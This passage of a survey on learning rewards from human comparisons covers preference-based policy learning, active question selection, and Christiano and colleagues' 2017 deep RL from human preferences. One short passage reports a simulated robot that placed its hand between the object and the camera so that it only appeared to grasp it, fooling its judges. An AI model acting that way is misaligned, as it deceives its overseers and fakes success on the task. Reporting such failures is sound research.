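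They proved that this search works on an artificial problem, but the proof doesn't extend to anything like a real robot. In this problem, the robot starts at the left end of a row of N positions and should reach the right end. Each new variation has a probability of at least 1/(eN), where e ≈ 2.72, of going exactly one position further than the best policy so far. With 20 positions, that is at least one chance in 55. If a variation does go one position further, the program chooses it for the next demonstration.

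### A maze and a pair of robots

All the 2011 experiments took place in a simulator called Roborobo, although the method was meant to work without one. A program using a fixed rule ranked the runs in place of a human expert. This made the experiments repeatable, and Akrour and colleagues averaged each result over 41 repetitions, but it left out human hesitation, boredom and mistakes.

In the first robot task, a single robot had to cross a maze within 2,000 time steps. Its sensors reached only 6 centimetres, so they gave the same readings everywhere far from a wall. The simulated expert preferred the run that got closer to the goal or reached it sooner. On average, the robot reached the goal after 39 demonstrations. A comparison method that used the same search, but sent every variation to the expert instead of screening them with a learned score, needed 140.

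In the second task, which was closer to a swarm, two robots with the same policy started from random positions and had to explore an arena together. The simulated expert counted the patches of floor that either robot explored while the other was nearby. Under most policies the robots wandered apart, so good runs were rare and screening helped more. The learned score cut the number of demonstrations by a factor of about ten.

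These savings in the expert's time require many more runs by the robot. In the maze, it tried 70 variations between one demonstration and the next, so 39 demonstrations took roughly 2,600 unwatched runs, compared with 140 runs for the method without a score. That trade-off is worthwhile in a simulator, but on a physical robot, someone would have to charge the battery and put the robot back at the start each time.

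Akrour and colleagues also tried fitting the score to the network's 121 weights instead of to the shares of time, but this saved nothing compared with having no learned score. The expert judges behaviour, which can change sharply when the network's weights barely change. For example, a slightly stronger tendency to turn left at an obstacle may send the robot down a different corridor for the rest of the run. The choice of description therefore mattered more than the ranking method. Describing behaviour by shares of time is also the method's main weakness, because the number of clusters grows exponentially as they become finer.

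Comparisons weren't always necessary. On a four-by-four grid, a program that ignored the expert and searched for new behaviour found an optimal policy after about 20 steps, ten fewer than preference-based policy learning needed. In the maze, the same program did worse than the method that sent everything to the expert.

### Ranking actions instead of runs

At the same conference, Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues applied preferences to single decisions in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (2011). In a given state, their program tries each available action, follows the current policy from there to the end, and ranks the actions by their outcomes. It learns to predict such rankings in other states, and the new policy takes the action predicted to rank highest in each state. The process then repeats with this new policy. Earlier programs of this type trained a classifier to pick out the best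 action and treated all the others alike, whereas a ranking also records which action is second best.

Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, used a simulated cancer treatment with four possible drug doses as one of their test problems. A higher dose shrinks the tumour but makes the patient sicker, and the patient may die. Standard reinforcement learning needs a number for the death, and any number is arbitrary, like the penalty for a crash in the driving rewards. A doctor comparing two treatments can prefer the one the patient survives without assigning a number to the death. An important motive for learning from preferences was that, in many real tasks, numerical feedback is unavailable or someone has made it up to suit the algorithm.

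A ranking of actions depends on the policy the robot follows afterwards. Overtaking may be the best action if the car then drives well and the worst if it doesn't, so the rankings go out of date as the policy improves. The scores that people gave the virtual dog had the same drawback. A score for whole runs stays useful for longer, and a designer can even reuse it with a different type of controller.

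### A distribution over policies

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, left out the score altogether. They assumed in 2012 that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers whichever run looks more like it. For a run and a candidate policy, let d be the average distance between the run and what that policy would have done from the same starting state, adding up the differences in state and action at every step. If the candidate is the expert's target, then

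P(first run preferred) = Φ((d₂ − d₁) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ measures how unreliable the expert is. If the first run is closer by exactly σ, the expert picks it 84 per cent of the time. The program starts with a prior that favours policies with small parameters and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each policy after every answer. In the experiments, it then drew a large sample of policies from this distribution and used the most probable one.

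The expert saw two short runs from the same starting state. Each run usually lasted 10 steps, but runs on a simulated bicycle lasted 300, which is a few seconds of a 30,000-step ride. Wilson and colleagues tested the method on the bicycle, Mountain Car, a cart that balances a pole, and a two-link gymnast that swings up into a handstand. The expert was again a program, this time following a policy the researchers had designed by hand. The method learned the target policy in all four tasks. With randomly chosen questions, it needed 25 answers for the gymnast but more than 500 for Mountain Car, where random pairs of policies often behaved almost identically. Mountain Car took 50 answers when the method instead chose the questions expected to change its estimate of the expert's policy most.

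Wilson and colleagues objected that the 2011 method requires long runs and an expert who can judge how well a whole policy performs, whereas two short runs are easier to compare. Akrour and colleagues replied in later papers that short runs are informative only if someone knows where to start them. Wilson and colleagues' bicycle experiment supports this reply. From most positions the bicycle falls whatever the policy does, so they started it only from nearly balanced positions. They also needed a simulator that could start from any chosen state, which a swarm designer lacks. When researchers trained deep neural networks on human comparisons in 2017, they cut short clips from the learner's own runs, so they didn't need to choose starting states.

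A model that assumes the expert has a target policy predicts that they'll reject a quicker way of getting the car out of the valley if it looks unfamiliar. An expert who wants the car out would presumably welcome it, even if they had never thought of it, which is not a problem for models that score results.

### When the person answers wrongly

People give wrong answers mostly when two runs are nearly as good as each other, and near the start of training nearly all runs are equally bad. Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, went back to scoring whole runs but added a model of these mistakes. Let z be the true difference in score between two runs. If z is larger than some threshold δ, the person always picks the better run. Below the threshold, the probability of picking it is

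½ + z / (2δ),

which falls to a coin toss when the runs are equally good.

The program doesn't know δ. It could assume one fixed value for each person, but then a single large blunder might rule out the correct weights for good. Akrour and colleagues instead let δ take a new value for every answer, anywhere between 0 and a maximum M. Averaging over these values gives

P(better run preferred) = ½ + (z / 2M) × (1 + log(M / z)).

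With M = 1, a person comparing two runs that differ by 0.25 chooses correctly 80 per cent of the time, rising to 92 per cent at a difference of 0.5. From 1 upwards the person is never wrong, whereas the Bradley–Terry model always leaves some chance of a mistake. The program uses these probabilities to update a distribution over all possible weights. It shows the person one new run at a time, and the person says whether that run is better than the best so far.

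In an experiment on a grid of 25 squares, Akrour and colleagues varied both how reliable a simulated person was and how reliable the program assumed them to be. The same simulated person made more mistakes when the program assumed they were less reliable. Sebag, Akrour and Schoenauer (2015), in *Learning with the human in the loop*, explain that a program that assumes low reliability draws weak conclusions from each answer, so it keeps showing pairs of runs with similar scores, which are the pairs people confuse. If the program instead assumes that a competent person is reliable, it improves quickly, and its questions then become easier to answer. Real people might not show the same pattern, since they also get tired and change their minds.

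The table gives the approximate number of comparisons needed in each test, next to the figures that Akrour and colleagues quote for Wilson's method.

| Task | Programming by feedback | Wilson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 2 | 15 |
| Keeping a bicycle upright | 15 | 20 |
| Reaching a square on the 25-square grid | 30 | not tested |
| Nao robot reaching a set posture, 13 states | 10 | not tested |
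| Nao robot reaching a set posture, 20 states | 24 | not tested |

The pole task took only two comparisons because the researchers had done much of the work beforehand. They described each run with nine features, one of which measured how long the pole stayed near upright, so the program only had to learn to favour that feature. It had also already learned how the cart moves from 33,000 recorded transitions. On the grid, the features were the times spent in each of the 25 squares, which gave the program no information about which squares were neighbours. Akrour and colleagues think this is why the grid task took 30 comparisons. Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall, learned simple postures such as raising a hand, with results averaged over five repetitions.

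### Judging a real robot

The most direct evidence that a person can train a robot this way comes from work with the e-puck, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The research was part of Symbrion, a European project that aimed to make swarm robots dock with one another to form larger machines. Docking requires precise alignment. In *Interactive Robot Education*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag tried a simpler task, in which one e-puck had to drive up to a stationary one with its lights on.

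They divided what the camera saw into 16 states, one for each combination of five distances and three directions, plus one for having no lights in view. The robot could stay still, move forward or backward, or turn left or right. It ran each policy for 80 time steps. The judge then triggered its front sensors to mean "better than the best so far" or its back sensors to mean "worse", and put the robot back at the start. *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, another paper by the same three researchers on the trial, adds the side sensors for "neither", because some pairs of runs were equally useless.

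In all five repetitions, the robot reached its target after five answers. Some states between the start and the target gained weight at first and lost it later, as the 2011 paper had predicted. In one repetition, the judge mistakenly preferred a run that had spent much less time at the target. The weight for having no lights in view then rose above all the others, and the robot's policy got worse, but it recovered after one more round.

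The researchers acted as the judges and made a mistake even though they knew the algorithm well. The robot already had a table of how each action would change its state, and the task was easy because the robot could reach the target without losing sight of it. The trial shows that the method can cope with a real judge's error, but five repetitions of an easy task are too little evidence to estimate how often it will.

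The same researchers tested this version of the method on a simulated grid, using a program as the judge that preferred whichever run reached the goal first. After 60 answers, the learner had mastered the task in only 75 per cent of repetitions. The researchers mainly blamed a shortcut in how the learner sampled possible weights, but they also suspected that the judge's standard was too coarse. It ignored how long a run stayed at the goal, so the learner had little reason to stop exploring. A judge has to distinguish bad runs from very bad ones at the start of training, and good runs from very good ones at the end.

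### How far one bit goes

One objection to learning from comparisons is that each gives at most one bit of information, and only if both answers were equally likely beforehand. If the program had assigned one answer a probability of 90 per cent, the person's answer gives 0.47 bits on average. If the person is wrong one time in ten, even the best question gives only 0.53 bits. By contrast, a demonstration with 80 choices among five actions can contain up to 186 bits.

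Sebag (2014), in *Machine learning and the expert in the loop*, uses the game of Twenty Questions to explain how a few answers can be enough. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2²⁰ possibilities, or about a million, more than the number of words anyone is likely to think of. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) likewise concluded that a couple of dozen bits can be enough in *APRIL*, a version of their method that chooses its demonstrations more carefully. The aim is to find one good policy, so most of the person's other preferences don't matter.

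The e-puck trial shows both the strength and the limits of this argument. With 16 states and five actions, there are 5¹⁶ (about 150 billion) possible policies, and identifying one takes about 37 bits. Five answers of "better" or "worse" supply at most five bits. They were enough because the robot used them to estimate roughly which states were good, rather than to choose among policies. It then worked out how to reach those states from its table of how actions change states. Most of the missing information came from the researchers, who had defined the states and supplied the table.

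In the maze, where nobody had supplied such knowledge, the expert provided more information than the number of demonstrations suggests. The expert ranked each new run against all the earlier ones, and a complete ranking of 39 runs contains up to 154 bits. The rest of the robot's information came from 2,600 runs that the expert did not watch.

Even 154 bits is little information when a run's description can have hundreds of clusters, each with its own weight. Many sets of weights would fit the same ranking, and the program takes the smallest. This preference is a rule of thumb, like the one Ng and Russell used to choose among the rewards that fit an expert's policy. It worked well enough to get a robot through a maze, where the expert kept seeing new runs and could correct a misleading score. A score that guided a robot for a long time without further comparisons would depend much more on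 the rule of thumb being right.

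## Choosing which question to ask the person

Comparisons take little effort from the person, but they take time on a physical robot. The robot has to perform each run, somebody has to put it back at the start, and the person has to watch. At two minutes a question, thirty questions take an hour. Some of that hour is wasted if earlier answers already imply what the person will say. Researchers therefore began letting the program choose its own questions, which is known as active learning.

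### Learning the reward or finding a good policy

A program can choose questions to learn the reward accurately or to find a good policy quickly, and the best question for one aim may not be the best for the other. Suppose four reward functions are equally likely, and the best run so far scores 5 under all of them. The robot can show one of two new runs, and a person who never makes mistakes says whether it beats the best so far.

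| New run | Score under rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Information from the answer | Expected score of the run the person picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 6, 4, 4 | 1 bit | 5.5 |
| B | 13, 0, 0, 0 | 0.81 bits | 7 |

Run A splits the rewards two and two, so either answer rules out half of them. Run B splits them three and one. The answer will probably be "worse", which rules out only one reward, so on average the question yields ¼ × log₂ 4 + ¾ × log₂ (4/3) = 0.81 bits. But there is a one-in-four chance that B scores 13, and otherwise the robot still has the old run, which scores 5. If this is the last question, B is better. If there is time for another, two even splits would identify the reward for certain, and the robot could then plan the best run for it.

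Experiments also show this difference. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) reports two measures of success in a simulated driving task with ten features. Alignment measures how closely the direction of the learned weights matches that of the true weights, with 1 being a perfect match. Relative reward is the resulting behaviour's reward under the true weights, as a share of the best possible. After 20 questions, choosing questions to reduce uncertainty about the weights gave an alignment of 0.77. Choosing them to find the mistakes in behaviour that would lose the most reward gave only 0.67, but both methods achieved 97 per cent of the best possible reward.

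### Expected utility of selection

Akrour and colleagues designed APRIL, their 2012 method, to find a good policy soon. Their 2011 method had rated new runs by a single learned score plus a separate bonus for novelty. APRIL instead considers every set of weights w that agrees with the person's answers so far. If the best run has the description u* and a new run has the description u, the value of showing the new run is the average of

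max(w·u, w·u*)

over all those weights. This is the expected utility of selection, and the last column of the table above is an example of it.

Calculating the average exactly is impractical when runs have many features, so APRIL trains the ranking support vector machine twice for each candidate. One training run assumes that the person will prefer the new run and gives weights w⁺. The other assumes that the person will prefer the old one and gives w⁻. The approximate value is

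w⁺·u / F(w⁺) + w⁻·u* / F(w⁻),

where F is the quantity that the support vector machine minimises: half the squared length of the weights, plus a penalty for any slack. A large F means that the imagined answer is hard to reconcile with the earlier ones, so it counts for less.

With APRIL's formula, the program no longer needs a separate bonus for exploration. In the earlier example, a run with time shares of (0.2, 0.8, 0) had beaten one with (0.6, 0.4, 0). The 2011 score then ranked an untried run with (0, 1, 0) above one that spent half its time in a new cluster, (0, 0.5, 0.5), but APRIL's formula reverses that order. For (0, 0.5, 0.5), the two support vector machines give weights of (−2, 0.5, 1.5) and (−0.67, 1.83, −1.17), with F equal to 3.25 and 2.58, so the value is 1/3.25 + 1.33/2.58 ≈ 0.82. The run with (0, 1, 0) gets only about 0.4, because the earlier answer already implies that it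 will win.

Akrour and colleagues tested APRIL on Mountain Car and on a version of the simulated cancer treatment in which the dose could take any value. A program stood in for the expert, and in the cancer task it preferred the treatment with the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity after twelve months. Abbeel and Ng's inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from an expert's demonstration, found the best policy in its second round on the cancer task and after about seven rounds on Mountain Car. APRIL had no demonstration and matched its performance after about 15 comparisons on each task.

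Fifteen bits is little information from which to learn a good policy. But Akrour and colleagues did not run APRIL with random questions on these two tasks, so the results don't show how much the choice of questions helped. They did try random questions in an artificial test, in which the program had to find a high-scoring point among 1,000. APRIL's criterion worked well there, but random selection caught up as the number of dimensions rose from 10 to 100.

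### Asking only when it matters

A program can also save the person's time by not asking questions whose answers it can predict. Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014), in *Active Reward Learning*, applied this idea to a robot hand learning to grasp. They asked for numerical ratings rather than comparisons, because psychology experiments suggest that people can convey between 1.6 and 3.9 bits in one such judgement. The reward model has to allow for noise in the ratings.

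Their reward model is a Gaussian process, which predicts a rating from the ratings of similar outcomes. It also gives a standard deviation for each prediction, which grows as an outcome gets less like anything the person has rated. On the real robot, each round of learning went as follows:

1. The robot tries 15 grasps and records the force at each fingertip.
2. The program looks through all the grasps so far for the one most likely to beat the best-rated grasp.
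3. If the person has not rated that grasp and its standard deviation is more than three times the estimated noise in the ratings, the robot repeats it and asks for a rating. The program then goes back to step 2.
4. Otherwise the questions stop, and reinforcement learning improves the policy using the predicted ratings.

The hand had five fingers and 15 joints, and the object was a small cardboard box weighted with metal bars. In each of three trials the robot made 150 attempts and learned to lift the box without changing its orientation. The first trial took 6 ratings and the second 12. The third took 27, because a thumb joint failed after about 80 attempts and the old grasp stopped working. The robot began to produce outcomes unlike any that the person had rated, and it asked for many more ratings until it found another way to hold the box.

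With a hand-written reward based on total fingertip force, the robot also learned to pick up the box, but not to keep the box's orientation. Daniel and colleagues call that reward naive, so outperforming it is weak evidence for the learned reward. The learned reward's transfer to a new object is better evidence. Using only the ratings from the first trial, the robot learned to grasp a wooden pestle, though the researchers tried this only once. Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2015) later added a criterion called expected policy divergence, which scores a question by how much the answer is likely to change the policy, and tested it on a real robot swinging up a pendulum.

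A robot's uncertainty about what a person wants can be a poor reason to ask them. Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, trained a simulated car in advance for many driving tastes, then had it ask its passenger which of two actions to take. It asked only if the answer was likely to improve the expected return by more than a set threshold. For example, a car stuck behind a slower one might ask whether to brake or overtake, since a cautious passenger and an impatient one would want different things.

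In a study with 22 people, this car asked 8.2 questions on average and missed the passenger's preferred speed by 8 per cent. A car that asked at random times asked 8.8 questions and missed by 11 per cent. A third car, which asked whenever it was uncertain, asked 10.3 questions and missed by 15 per cent. On average, 8.5 of its questions repeated the previous one.

### From volume removal to easier questions

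All these programs chose among runs or actions they already had. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) described a program that instead constructed each question from scratch. For a simulated car in traffic, the program calculated two new trajectories that obeyed the car's dynamics, designed so that the answer would reveal as much as possible about the driver's preferences.

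The program keeps a probability distribution over the possible weights. When the person answers, each set of weights loses probability according to how badly it predicted that answer. The program looks for the pair of trajectories that removes the most probability, or volume, even if the person gives the less informative answer:

maximise min{ E[1 − P(first preferred | w)], E[1 − P(second preferred | w)] },

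where E is the average over the distribution of weights. In simulations, this method found the true weights faster than random questions or questions chosen from a fixed set of trajectories. The user study was small. As Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2020) recount in *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning*, ten people answered ten questions each. Their own study put active questions to a more practical use. Users drew traffic rules for a vehicle in a factory, and the program then showed them routes that broke some of the rules to save time. Nearly all users accepted some of these routes, and within 20 questions the vehicle's performance improved by 14 per cent on average.

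In *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), Bıyık, Palan and colleagues pointed out a flaw in volume removal. The volume removal objective is highest when the average predicted chance of each answer is one half. This happens with a perfect question, where half the possible weights clearly favour one trajectory and half clearly favour the other, but it also happens when the two trajectories are identical and the answer reveals nothing. Volume removal had worked in practice only because the optimiser usually got stuck on some other pair before it found this useless solution.

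Bıyık and colleagues replaced volume removal with information gain:

entropy of the predicted answer − average entropy of the answer if w were known.

The first term is high when the program cannot predict the answer. The second is high when the person would hesitate whatever their preferences are, so subtracting it favours questions that are easy to answer.

| Pair of trajectories | Volume removal | Information gain |
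|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.5 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Half the weights give the first an 80% chance, half give the second an 80% chance | 0.5 | 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 |
| Half the weights make the first certain, half make the second certain | 0.5 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

For instance, a program learning how fast an arm should move, from 0 to 10 metres per second, might have the person compare 4.9 with 5.1. The answer would rule out half the range, but nobody could see the difference between the two speeds.

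Information gain takes no more computation than volume removal, and it also gives the program a natural point to stop asking. If each question places some burden on the person, such as the time it takes to answer, the program should stop once no question yields enough information to justify that burden. In simulations of four tasks, choosing questions by information gain cut the average number of wrong answers per simulated user from between 5.1 and 6.0 to between 2.8 and 3.5. Fifteen people then answered questions about two simulated tasks, and twelve about a real Fetch robot, which has one arm on a wheeled base. They found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also compared the final results and preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from those questions.

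Information gain was the standard criterion by 2025, according to *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025). But it is still designed to produce an accurate reward rather than good behaviour, and *Improving through Interaction* (2026) describes the trouble this causes late in learning. The program looks for options that score equally under its current estimate of the weights, because it cannot predict how the person will rank them. Once the estimate is nearly right, the person also finds these options nearly equal, so the questions become hard to answer again, and the options may not be good ones.

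### Starting from a demonstration

Even well-chosen comparisons take a long time to narrow down the possible rewards. A demonstration narrows them down faster, but a person struggling with a joystick or keyboard may not show what they want. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) combines the two in a method called DemPref. It first applies Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to the demonstration, then uses the resulting distribution over weights as the prior for actively chosen comparisons.

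In simulation, one demonstration and 10 comparisons gave as accurate a reward as 30 comparisons alone in a driving task, 35 in a moon-landing game and 20 in a reaching task. More demonstrations did not always help. In the reaching task, which is harder to demonstrate, three demonstrations gave a worse result than one because they made the program put more weight on an inaccurate prior.

Palan and colleagues then had 15 people teach a real Fetch robot to reach a goal while avoiding a block and keeping its arm low. Each person trained it twice, once with five demonstrations and once with DemPref, using one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The robot was then tested with the objects rearranged. Participants judged that it did the task better after DemPref training, and they said they would rather use DemPref again (p = 0.02 for both). After training on demonstrations alone, the robot often did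 not try to reach the goal, because it had learned to avoid the block too strongly and the block was closer to the arm in one of the tests.

The participants did not find DemPref easier to use, though. The program took about 45 seconds to generate each question, so they spent about 11 minutes waiting, and several complained. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) had already worked on this problem in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* by generating questions in batches. The DemPref study also had no group that answered random questions, so it is stronger evidence for combining demonstrations with comparisons than for choosing the comparisons actively.

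A prior from demonstrations can also place high confidence in the wrong weights for features the demonstrator neglected. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may keep the cup well away from a laptop but forget about the person sitting nearby. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, treat each feature according to how well the demonstrations covered it. Their program keeps what it learned about the laptop but discards what it learned about the distance to the person. A language model identifies irrelevant objects, and the program assumes their weights are near zero. This leaves the most uncertainty about the neglected feature, so choosing questions by information gain leads to questions about it. The robot also tells the person what to focus on. In simulation, the corrected prior outperformed a standard prior by up to 30.8 per cent when there were few questions.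 In a user study, the corrected prior and these explanations each improved the learned reward, and they worked better together.

### Chosen questions against random ones

The simplest test of this work is to compare chosen questions with random ones. In the simulated driving task from 2021, where people could answer "first", "second" or "about equal", 20 random questions gave an alignment of 0.64, while 20 questions chosen by information gain gave 0.77. The resulting behaviour differed much less, earning 94 per cent of the best possible reward with random questions and 97 per cent with information gain.

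Wilde and colleagues also tried a slider that let people show how much they preferred one option. With the slider, random questions led to an alignment of 0.75 and 97 per cent of the reward, so letting people give more expressive answers helped about as much as choosing better questions. In a study with 18 people who used the slider, answers to ten chosen questions predicted their other answers clearly better than answers to ten random ones. They also rated the final motion higher when the questions were chosen, but that difference was only borderline (p ≈ 0.05).

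Newer robotics results also show a larger improvement in the learned reward than in the robot's behaviour. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) presents CRED, a method that also designs the surroundings in which the robot performs the two options. With ten simulated users, it reduced the error in the learned reward by 84 per cent on a grid and 97 per cent on street maps, compared with the best rival method. The accuracy of the resulting policies rose by only 5 percentage points on the grid and 1 on the street maps. A more accurate reward may still help when the robot moves to new surroundings. In a later user study with six questions per task, *CRED* (2026) reports that people found the method's questions less mentally demanding and easier to judge.

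Most of these methods learn only a handful of weights, so a program can estimate its uncertainty about them well. This is much harder for a neural network with thousands of parameters. A common solution is to train several networks and ask the person the questions on which they disagree, but this takes a lot of computation when the networks are large. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) instead describes one network's parameters with a much smaller set of numbers and updates a probability distribution over those numbers after each answer. On simulated control tasks, this method learned at least as much from each comparison as four widely used alternatives and ran much faster. Policies trained on its rewards performed about as well as those trained with the other methods.

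For large language models, chosen questions seem to have only a small advantage over random ones. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares the two approaches with the same number of questions and finds random questions hard to beat. This is probably because a well-trained language model already produces good and varied answers, so even a random pair of them makes a reasonable question. Random pairs are less useful for a robot at the start of its training, because both runs in a pair are usually equally bad.

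## Training a neural reward model on short clips

Before 2017, most reward functions learned from human comparisons were weighted sums of a few features. Deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks as policies, had learned to play Atari games from the screen image, but it needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could watch. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues, mainly at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind, combined deep reinforcement learning with learning rewards from comparisons. They wanted people without technical training to be able to teach behaviour they could recognise but not demonstrate.

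### Three processes at once

The method uses two neural networks. One is the policy. The other is a reward model, which takes what the machine observed and did at one step and outputs a number. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in a game or a simulated world, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm improves it, using the reward model's output as the reward.
2. A program cuts pairs of short clips from these runs and shows them to a person, who says which is better.
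3. Another program fits the reward model to all the comparisons so far and passes the new version to the first process.

None of the processes waits for the others, so the policy can gain hours of experience while the person answers a few questions. But the reward keeps changing while the policy learns, so Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient algorithms, which cope fairly well with a changing reward. Like COACH, these algorithms adjust the policy directly.

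The clips last one to two seconds. For each pair, a judge can choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the program discards pairs marked "can't tell". Most of the judges were contractors, who took three to five seconds per pair.

The contractors were instructed to judge only what happened in the clip and to ignore how the robot got into that situation. This matters because the two clips usually start from different situations, and one robot may already be lying on its back. The instruction also steers people towards judging by summed reward, as the method assumes, and away from judging by regret, which Knox and colleagues later found better describes how people choose.

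### From one answer to a reward for every step

To predict an answer, the program adds up the reward model's outputs over each clip, which is 15 to 60 steps long in the robot tasks. It then puts the difference between the two sums into the Bradley–Terry formula. The loss for one comparison is

−log(probability that the model gave to the person's answer),

and training minimises the total over all comparisons. This is the cross-entropy loss, the usual one for training classifiers.

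If the summed rewards for two clips are 5 and 3, the formula gives a probability of 0.88 that a person prefers the first clip. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which lowers the probability to 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.84. If the person picks the second clip, the loss is 1.85, compared with 2.13 without the random-answer term.

The difference is larger for more obvious pairs. If the sums differ by 10, a wrong answer gives a loss of about 3 with the term and 10 without it, so an accidental answer has less influence on the reward model. Akrour and colleagues assumed in 2014 that nobody makes a mistake once two runs differ enough. Under this model, the person picks the worse clip at least 5 per cent of the time, however obvious the choice.

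A single comparison doesn't show which moment of the clip the person liked. Training on it raises the reward for every step in the chosen clip and lowers the reward for every step in the other. But the same network scores the steps in every clip, so after hundreds of comparisons, it gives high rewards mostly to the kinds of steps that appear more often in chosen clips.

A network can easily memorise 700 answers, so Christiano and colleagues kept theirs small, with two layers of 64 units for the robots. They also penalised large weights. They held back about 37 per cent of the comparisons from training and strengthened the penalty if the error on these rose too far above the training error.

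They normally trained an ensemble of three such networks, each on a different random sample of the comparisons, and averaged the outputs. The program drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and showed the person the pairs on which the three networks disagreed most.

The program normalised each network's output before averaging, then gave the final reward a mean of zero and a fixed spread. The zero mean sets the reward's zero point, which comparisons of equally long clips do not determine.

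Christiano and colleagues removed early endings from all the tasks, because ending a run when the robot falls over would reveal that falling is bad. They also blacked out the score on the Atari screens, so the policy had to learn its goal from the comparisons.

### Simulated robots, Atari games and a backflip

The researchers used simulated robots on eight standard tasks, such as making a one-legged "hopper" or a four-legged "ant" travel to the right. Each task has a built-in reward, which the researchers hid from the learner and used to measure its success. They compared 700 human answers with 350, 700 or 1,400 artificial ones, which a program calculated from the hidden reward.

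With 700 answers, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight tasks, though training was less stable. Human answers ranged from half as useful as artificial ones to equally useful, depending on the task. With 1,400 artificial answers, the learner did slightly better than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward also credits behaviour that usually leads to reward later, which makes learning easier. In the published version, they add that a change in the scale of the rewards could also explain the improvement.

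On the ant task, training on people's answers worked clearly better than training on the artificial ones. The contractors had instructions to prefer an ant that was standing upright, which turned out to be a useful hint. The built-in reward included a similar bonus for being upright, but it helped less.

These results are weaker evidence about human judges than they may seem. Each human result comes from one training run, and one of the researchers gave the answers for two of the eight tasks. The instructions also came close to stating the hidden reward. For the hopper, contractors had to compare how far its centre had moved to the right and, if the clips were about equal, how high it was. They were applying someone else's rule to a video, which is easier than conveying a goal of their own.

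For the seven Atari games, people answered 5,500 questions per game, after playing the game themselves for five minutes. The results varied more:

- In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 artificial answers were enough to match or nearly match learning from the real score.
- In Seaquest, artificial answers led to nearly the same level, but more slowly.
- In Space Invaders and Breakout, the learner improved a great deal with artificial answers but never caught up.
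- In Qbert, artificial answers eventually worked, but with human answers the learner could not get past the first level. Short clips of this game may be too confusing to judge.
- In Enduro, a driving game, the learner did better with human answers than the same algorithm did with the real score.

Enduro gives points for overtaking, which a beginner almost never manages by accident. People rewarded any progress towards passing a car, so the learner could improve before it managed to overtake. In most games, the human answers were as useful as the same number of artificial ones, or slightly less useful. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's announcement of the work, said that the method "failed to work at all" in a couple of games, such as Qbert and Breakout.

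The method is meant to teach behaviour for which no reward exists. The hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. It took 800 comparisons to teach a two-legged "cheetah" to run on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach a car in the game Enduro to stay level with other cars. The researchers made the comparisons themselves and judged the results by eye.

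According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the hopper gained about 70 hours of simulated experience while it learned to flip. The 900 pairs of clips contain about 45 minutes of video, or roughly 1 per cent of that. The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, which multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a factor that depended on height and movement. With this reward the hopper also flipped, but much less elegantly, according to OpenAI.

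People can only judge what they can see. In one test, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture to help the judges see depth.

Answering five thousand questions about a game took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage, while a day of computing cost about $25. Christiano and colleagues concluded that there was little to gain from reducing the number of questions further. This conclusion holds for a simulator, which runs much faster than real time. A physical robot would have to run continuously for almost three days to collect 70 hours of experience, and it would fall repeatedly during that time.

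### What each part contributed

Christiano and colleagues repeated the experiments using artificial answers, removing or changing one part of the method at a time. Replacing clips with single frames in the robot tasks made the results much worse for the same number of answers. Longer clips are more informative, though each frame contributes less. People need a moment to understand what they are looking at, so making clips shorter than one or two seconds saves them hardly any time. Above that length, longer clips take longer to judge. The researchers therefore used the shortest clips that did not waste the judges' time.

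In another test, the researchers trained the reward model on each clip's exact total reward instead of on comparisons. Comparisons worked much better in the robot tasks, even though an exact total contains more information. This is probably because the size of the rewards varies a lot in these tasks, which makes exact totals hard for a network to predict. In the Atari games, where the researchers used little more than the sign of each reward, neither method was consistently better. The test did not cover scores given by people, which the researchers had found much less consistent than comparisons.

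Choosing questions by disagreement helped less than one might expect, and in some tasks it gave worse results than choosing them at random. The difficulty of the questions cannot explain this, because the program that answered them could detect any difference. Christiano and colleagues call their criterion a crude approximation and would have preferred to choose questions by the expected value of the answer, as Akrour and colleagues did in APRIL.

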